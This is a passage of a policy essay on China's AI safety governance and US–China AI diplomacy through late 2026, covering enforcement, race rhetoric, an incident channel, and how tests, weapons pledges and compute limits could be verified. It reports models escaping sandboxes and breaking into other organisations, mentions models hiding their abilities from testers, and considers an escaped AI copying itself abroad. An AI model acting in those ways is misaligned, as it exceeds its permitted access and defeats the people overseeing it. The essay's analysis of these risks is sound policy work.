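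Xu has a point. The most alarming incidents have come from the strongest models, and most of those are American. A company without such a model has less risk to study or worry about. But Chinese models are only months behind, and Kimi K3 broke out of its sandbox only about a month after OpenAI's models did. A developer that waited until it felt the risk to prepare would have very little time. Xu's company also sells the chips Chinese developers would use to speed up.

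China's public debate about AI is hard to interpret because so few people can join it freely. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Yaqiu Wang, 2026) attributes the lack of public opposition to "control, not consent". Americans sue AI companies, protest against data centres and resign from laboratories with public warnings. The absence of similar actions in China doesn't mean that people there are content. This control also means that officials hear less from those who might notice a problem first, such as a frightened engineer at Moonshot.

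### Which rules officials enforce

Sceptics acknowledge that China has many rules, but say officials enforce the ones that protect the Party and use the rest when it suits them. In one version of this argument, Emmie Hine describes the rules as a "hammer" for later use.

The enforcement record partly supports them. In a campaign from April to June 2025, the Cyberspace Administration said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. Some of this protected people from face-swapping apps and fake nude pictures, but nearly all of it concerned content and missing paperwork. Neither Reuters nor Thorbecke mentions any action by Chinese regulators against Moonshot over Kimi K3's escape, and it isn't clear which current rule the company would have broken.

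Selective enforcement is common everywhere, and regulators have a fair reason to start with problems that already hurt people. Sheehan's explanation that regulators have learned from years of meetings with companies is also consistent with the record. His *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) found that safety had risen among Beijing's priorities but was still tied to competition and technological progress. Two years later, the third framework fits that description, with innovation as the first task and export controls among the risks.

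The shortage of people who can test models may be a bigger problem than a lack of will. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited by Thorbecke. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, admitted in September that compliance testing was still incomplete. In a state television report carried by 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), he said China urgently needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards. These checks are fairly basic. Finding out whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers is much harder, and even the best Western laboratories do it imperfectly.

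China has one advantage if its leaders decide to act on the warnings, because companies already submit their models to the regulator before a public launch. Without waiting for a national law, officials could expand this review, which already includes questions about Taiwan, to test for hacking, weapons and resistance to shutdown. They would need many more qualified testers, and they would have to extend the rules to models that companies use only inside their own laboratories, where AI is starting to do research on its successors.

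## What US–China talks have produced and what an agreement would need

By December 2026, after three years of official contact on AI, the American and Chinese governments had signed one declaration on catastrophic risk, issued one shared sentence about nuclear weapons, and set up a dialogue with an emergency channel. They had not agreed to any limits on their AI developers.

### From Bletchley to a two-year halt

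Britain invited China to the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, over the objections of some British politicians. China and the United States were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but committed the signatories to little beyond more discussion. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test powerful models before release.

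Two weeks later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their officials should talk about AI. The officials met once, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, later an Anthropic executive, helped lead an American team of technology specialists, while the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese team. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

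The clearest result came that November in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. It was a small step, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, and they didn't say how either could verify the other's compliance.

Official talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Informal contact continued, and Thorbecke counts a dozen meetings since 2023 between Chinese and Western groups, some including officials in a private capacity.

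### Three meetings in 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, says the visit made discussion of AI more pragmatic. American specialists were more doubtful. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls the promise of the new channels for dialogue "uncertain". In July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said Beijing was ready to carry out the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI, but he did not explain what it was.

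Several AI incidents over the summer gave the United States and China more to discuss. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also went beyond the limits of their tests, as the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* recounts.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already discussed it in Geneva. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

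After the visit, the White House announced a channel for incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

Trump's statements left little room for anything more ambitious. On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Two days later he said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI because America was far ahead (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

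The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", a remark quoted by jacquesthibs. Bessent told CNBC that people should take part in "any military decisions" involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But in the same interview he described the agreement as covering only "major" military operations, which is a much weaker promise. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

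### Where the two accounts differ

Each government published its own account of these meetings, and the accounts often differ.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Americans raised China's misuse of AI | China objected to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | People should control the use of nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | Both leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American term |
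| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People should take part in military decisions that use AI | AI should always stay under human control; nothing on military use |

The disagreement over the name shows how far the White House can overstate a polite reply. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported the foreign ministry's answer the day after the American announcement. In the full Chinese reply, the ministry also invited all parties to keep discussing the matter, which would be odd if Xi had already agreed to the new name. Two months later, China's state news agency, Xinhua, still used "artificial intelligence" in its account of Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" only in Trump's. According to Xinhua, Trump also called for closer cooperation on the technology, although he had said in September that he didn't want to open it up to China.

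The omission of the military pledge matters more. Official accounts of summits always leave things out, so the omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong. But China published the nuclear pledge in 2024, so it has been willing to put such promises in writing. Xi may have agreed to something general about human control that Bessent took to cover weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Until Beijing confirms the pledge, it is best treated as an American description of a private conversation.

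Xinhua reported that the United States and China would draw up an action plan for their relationship, and that Xi wanted closer communication to guard against AI risks. Xinhua did not say whether the exchange due by November had taken place, and neither did Bessent in the remarks AsiaOne quoted. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

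### China's own proposals

China prefers to negotiate about AI in bodies where developing countries have a say. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It backed a role for the United Nations, called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. In 2024 China supported an American resolution at the UN on safe AI, and a few months later the United States supported a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use AI. Neither resolution set binding limits on either country.

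China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 and launched it in July 2026 with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China presented it to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". The organisation therefore seems more likely to press for access to chips and models than for limits on how powerful models become.

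Western governments built a separate group for technical work, an international network of AI safety institutes. The United States hosted its first meeting in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members. China wasn't included. It had no equivalent institute at the time, and the Chinese association that might have represented it appeared three months later. So China, the only country besides the United States with several developers near the frontier, was absent when the network's members practised testing models together.

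American officials reject global governance of AI, and Chinese officials distrust rules written by small Western groups. A bilateral channel avoids both objections, which may be why it was the first new arrangement the two governments could agree on.

### How Western warnings sound in China

If American talk of a race makes Chinese people more determined to race, that supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear that such talk could be self-fulfilling. There is now quite good evidence that it creates distrust, but very little that it has changed what the Chinese government does.

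State media often interpret American safety proposals as attempts at containment. Thorbecke cites Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which warned beforehand that the September talks could become another way to hold back China's technology. In July Xi himself criticised "overstretching the national security concept". This suspicion has some basis because the United States has repeatedly used national security to justify blacklists and chip controls.

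Anthropic made matters worse by publishing its paper on keeping a lead of 12 to 24 months over China on May 14, 2026, the day Xi and Trump held talks in Beijing. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026), published in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, called the timing "inexplicably ill". When Dario Amodei and others proposed slowing AI down that September, China's foreign ministry responded with talk of "fearmongering". Trump dismissed similar fears that month by comparing them to "hoaxes", so on this point the two governments were closer to each other than to the American laboratories.

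Chinese commentators tend to look for a commercial motive behind Anthropic's stance on China. According to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), Liu Shaoshan, a director at an AI institute in Shenzhen, told the Global Times that Amodei may want to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open models. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that the technology site 36Kr called an earlier Anthropic complaint about distillation a lobbying document meant to help the company in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Western critics of the race narrative make much the same argument. Its weakness in both cases is that Amodei could profit from his beliefs and still hold them sincerely.

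Zhang thinks many Chinese analysts underestimate that sincerity (*How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026). She once explained to a well-informed Chinese acquaintance that Amodei wants chip controls because he prefers democracy and expects AI to bring great power. The acquaintance found this too simple to be the whole explanation.

Zhang's main example is a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes software at DeepSeek that makes models run efficiently on chips. He expects AI to match him at this work within a year. He wrote that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" because other companies would build such AI even if he stopped. He also wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post spread widely in September 2026, and even the state-owned news outlet Yicai covered it sympathetically. DeepSeek didn't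 endorse the post, but hadn't asked him to take it down by the time Zhang wrote.

Liu's argument closely resembles Aschenbrenner's. Both think advanced AI is coming anyway and that the wrong people must not control it, but they disagree about who those people are. Liu's remedy is less hostile because he wants to give everyone strong models, while Aschenbrenner wants to restrict access to them. Liu also felt forced into a race with other companies in general, not specifically with the United States.

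The effect of American words is hard to separate from that of American actions. The Chinese technology writer 脑极体 (2026), in *异教徒Anthropic，与全世界结仇*, lists several reasons for hostility to Anthropic. In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts to hold more than 28 million exchanges with Claude. Alibaba then told its staff to uninstall Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Users also found that it contained a hidden system for identifying and blocking people in China. Chinese engineers would probably still be angry if American companies kept these measures but stopped talking about a race.

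American capabilities could alarm Beijing even without any rhetoric. According to *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026), China promotes open AI abroad but privately fears Mythos, a closed American model it can't use. More polite language from Anthropic would not reduce that fear.

### What Chinese readers see of Western essays

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) gives a very different picture. Duff, a British diplomat on leave, studied 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western works on advanced AI, including Aschenbrenner's essay, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, and *AI 2027*, the scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. About 85 percent of the articles and posts took no position on the work they described. Most of the rest were friendly, and one popular account called Amodei "gentle and elegant".

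Chinese readers often didn't learn what these writers thought of China. All four works are largely about competition between the two countries, but only 43 percent of the Chinese sources mentioned it. The share was 60 percent for *AI 2027* and 18 percent for Amodei's essay. One financial news site translated nearly all of that essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities".

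Duff thinks the writers and editors mostly censored themselves, since the originals are freely available in China and some articles did discuss the sensitive parts. Some editors may also have thought their readers cared more about the technology than about geopolitics.

These omissions weaken the simplest version of the claim that talk of an AI race encourages one, because many Chinese readers read Amodei's warnings without his call to stay ahead of China. But the people who matter most, officials and leading engineers, can read the originals. Duff's work also appeared in May, before the quarrel over Alibaba and Amodei's September essay. Liu's supporters may have since learned what the translations left out, or they may be a different group.

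Some Chinese scepticism has little to do with America. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a common belief that the state could deal with a rogue AI by unplugging it, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. That might work for a system in one data centre, but it would be much less useful against a model that had copied itself to computers abroad.

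None of this shows that Beijing has spent more on AGI or relaxed a safety rule because of what Americans said. Stronger evidence would be an internal policy document that justified a crash programme by citing American plans to dominate. For now, the clearest harm from race talk is that it makes true warnings easier to dismiss. Chinese officials have less reason to believe that AI might escape control when the person warning them also wants to cut off their supply of chips.

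### Agreements, from easiest to hardest

The amount of trust an agreement needs depends on how much a country would lose if the other cheated, and on whether it would find out in time.

| Agreement | What someone has to check | Harm from cheating | Effect of chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Whether reports are honest and complete | Usually small | Companies with smuggled chips may hide incidents |
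| Shared safety research | Whether a method works | Small, unless it also makes AI more capable | Slight |
| Common testing | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Moderate | Slight, but distrust over access makes testing harder |
| Human control of weapons | Whether a person really decides | Possibly enormous | Almost none |
| Limits on development | Who has how many chips, and what they do with them | Possibly decisive | Both help and hinder |

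Incident reporting comes first because a country loses nothing if the other fails to report. If a Chinese model escaped and broke into an American bank, a quick call from Beijing could prevent the misunderstanding Xiao Qian fears. The two governments would have to decide in advance which incidents are serious enough to report, how quickly to report them and who would take the call.

The last point matters in practice, because China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The caller could also lie and describe a deliberate operation as an accident, so American officials would have to check any report against the bank's own records. Reports may also be incomplete, since a company that trained a model on smuggled chips won't want investigators asking where the model ran.

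Research is easier to check, because anyone with enough computing power can test a published method. Sharing it risks giving away something that also makes AI more capable. Sheehan's comparison of safety gains and capability gains is meant to limit that risk. There is plenty to share, and Thorbecke cites Concordia AI's finding that monthly Chinese output of frontier safety papers rose about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Chip controls don't stop researchers from reading each other's papers, though blacklisting a laboratory such as the Beijing Academy of AI may make Americans wary of working with it.

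### Testing each other's models

The two governments could agree on a set of tests for dangerous abilities, run them on their own countries' models and compare results, though each would have to trust the other's figures. Such an agreement would be a large change for some companies. According to Concordia, only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported any safety test results alongside a release in the past year.

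The US government can test Chinese models more easily than China can test American ones. It tested Kimi K3 a week after launch without Beijing's help, because Moonshot had made the model available. Chinese testers can't download Claude or GPT, and American companies restrict access from China. A fair scheme would have to give Chinese officials some way to check American results, perhaps through testers from a third country.

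A developer could also submit a harmless version of a model for testing and use another. To help detect this, inspectors could record the tested model's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its weights that changes if anyone alters them, and later compare it with that of the model in use. The test would still be unreliable if the model recognised it and hid its abilities, as China's own safety framework warns some models do. If both governments knew the questions in advance, their developers could also train models to pass.

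### Weapons and human control

Nobody can verify a promise about military AI by counting equipment. A drone that waits for an officer's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could change the software in minutes. Neither country would let the other inspect its nuclear command system. Chip controls offer little help either, because running a model in a weapon takes far less computing power than training one.

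The nuclear pledge is fairly likely to hold, since a leader gains almost nothing by letting a machine start a nuclear war. Autonomy is more useful in conventional weapons. If the enemy jams radio signals, a drone that can choose its own target will keep working, while one that needs permission won't. Bessent's wider version of the promise would therefore be hardest to keep during a war, when breaking it would help most.

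The word "involved" could also mean very little. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 50 targets is involved, but isn't really deciding. Even without inspections, the two governments could make the promise more meaningful by describing how much time and information their officers get. Joint exercises would give each side some idea of whether the other's description was true.

### Verifying a limit on development

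A limit on how powerful AI may become needs the most trust, because a country that secretly broke it might gain a lasting advantage. Computing power is the easiest thing to check. Suppose both countries banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, about one and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice, so a run at the limit would need about 32,000 of them to finish in 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, they might use around 45 megawatts of electricity, which would be difficult to hide from satellites and power companies.

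Better training methods would make the inspectors' job harder. On Epoch's figures, training Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, would have taken only about 1,900 of the same chips for 90 days, few enough to hide in an ordinary data centre. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved, or it would soon have little effect.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later hand over a log of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that the fingerprints matched. A developer would find it hard to fake a matching log without doing the training, but the method covers only chips that inspectors know about.

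Export controls help with that by making advanced chips scarce and encouraging sellers to keep track of them. But they also drive some of the trade underground, and smuggled chips are missing from the official count. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres could make this worse. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia leaves records with a foreign provider. If it moves to Huawei chips at home, outsiders will know much less about what it is doing.

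Washington could offer to relax its chip controls in return for inspections. Roytburg lists looser controls among Xi's main requests in September, which suggests Xi would value them. But Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, because China wanted to build its own. If Bessent is right, the offer is worth less to China than Xi's request suggests, and will be worth even less as Chinese chips improve.

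Chips would be hard to keep out of this negotiation. An equal limit on each training run would help China catch up, because the United States couldn't use its larger supply of chips to build bigger models. Freezing each country's total computing power would keep China far behind. Beijing would presumably reject the freeze and Washington would dislike the equal limit, so a deal would probably need a compromise between the two.

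Amodei suggested an order for these steps at the UN Security Council in September. Governments would begin with promises that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and finally create a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with a small version of the last step, probably because a channel for reporting incidents costs little and requires no inspections. It could still help with the other steps, because officials who have honestly reported a few accidents to each other will have a better idea of which promises they can believe.

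Beijing has enough power over its companies to enforce a limit if it wanted one. In the payoff model, a government has less reason to cheat the more dangerous it thinks the race is. Neither point explains how China's leaders might come to want a limit.

### The climate parallel

Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, looks for an answer in climate policy, where China also suspected a Western trap at first. China helped found the UN's scientific panel on climate change in 1988 but resisted binding limits on emissions for many years. Its power grid struggled to keep up with industry, and some Chinese commentators claimed that a Western "low-carbon conspiracy" aimed to stop China from developing. In 2007 President Hu Jintao argued that rich countries should cut emissions first, because they had caused most of the problem and could best afford to act.

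Chan thinks the turning point was China's own research. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect the country, and in 2006 they reported that it was already threatening food supplies and fragile ecosystems. Five years later Beijing made clean technology a central part of its Five-Year Plan. He concludes that China will take AI risks seriously when its officials see them as a domestic problem rather than a foreign demand, and that officials don't need to believe in AGI first.

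This account of how Beijing changes its mind is persuasive. Much of the old climate argument, including the fear of containment, is already recurring in the debate over AI. Beijing could also adapt Hu's argument to say that America should slow down first because it has most of the world's computing power. The parallel suggests that a Chinese study of what an escaped AI could do to China's banks and power grid would do more to persuade Beijing than another American essay.

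China continued to build solar panels and electric cars even though the United States twice withdrew from the Paris climate agreement. A safety policy that China adopted for its own reasons could likewise survive a dispute with the United States.

But clean energy offered China less dependence on imported oil and huge new export industries, while a limit on AI would mean giving something up. The climate parallel therefore fits safety testing and research, which make AI more useful, better than it fits a halt to development. Even on climate, agreeing that the danger was real didn't quickly reduce it. China's carbon dioxide emissions nearly doubled between 2006 and 2024.

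The pace is also very different. China's own assessment came 18 years after the UN panel was founded, and the Five-Year Plan came five years after that. That would be too slow if AI starts building its own successors within a few years, as some people expect. China has moved faster on AI, as the changes to its safety framework between 2024 and 2026 show. A serious accident inside China could speed this up further, but it would be terrible to have to rely on one.
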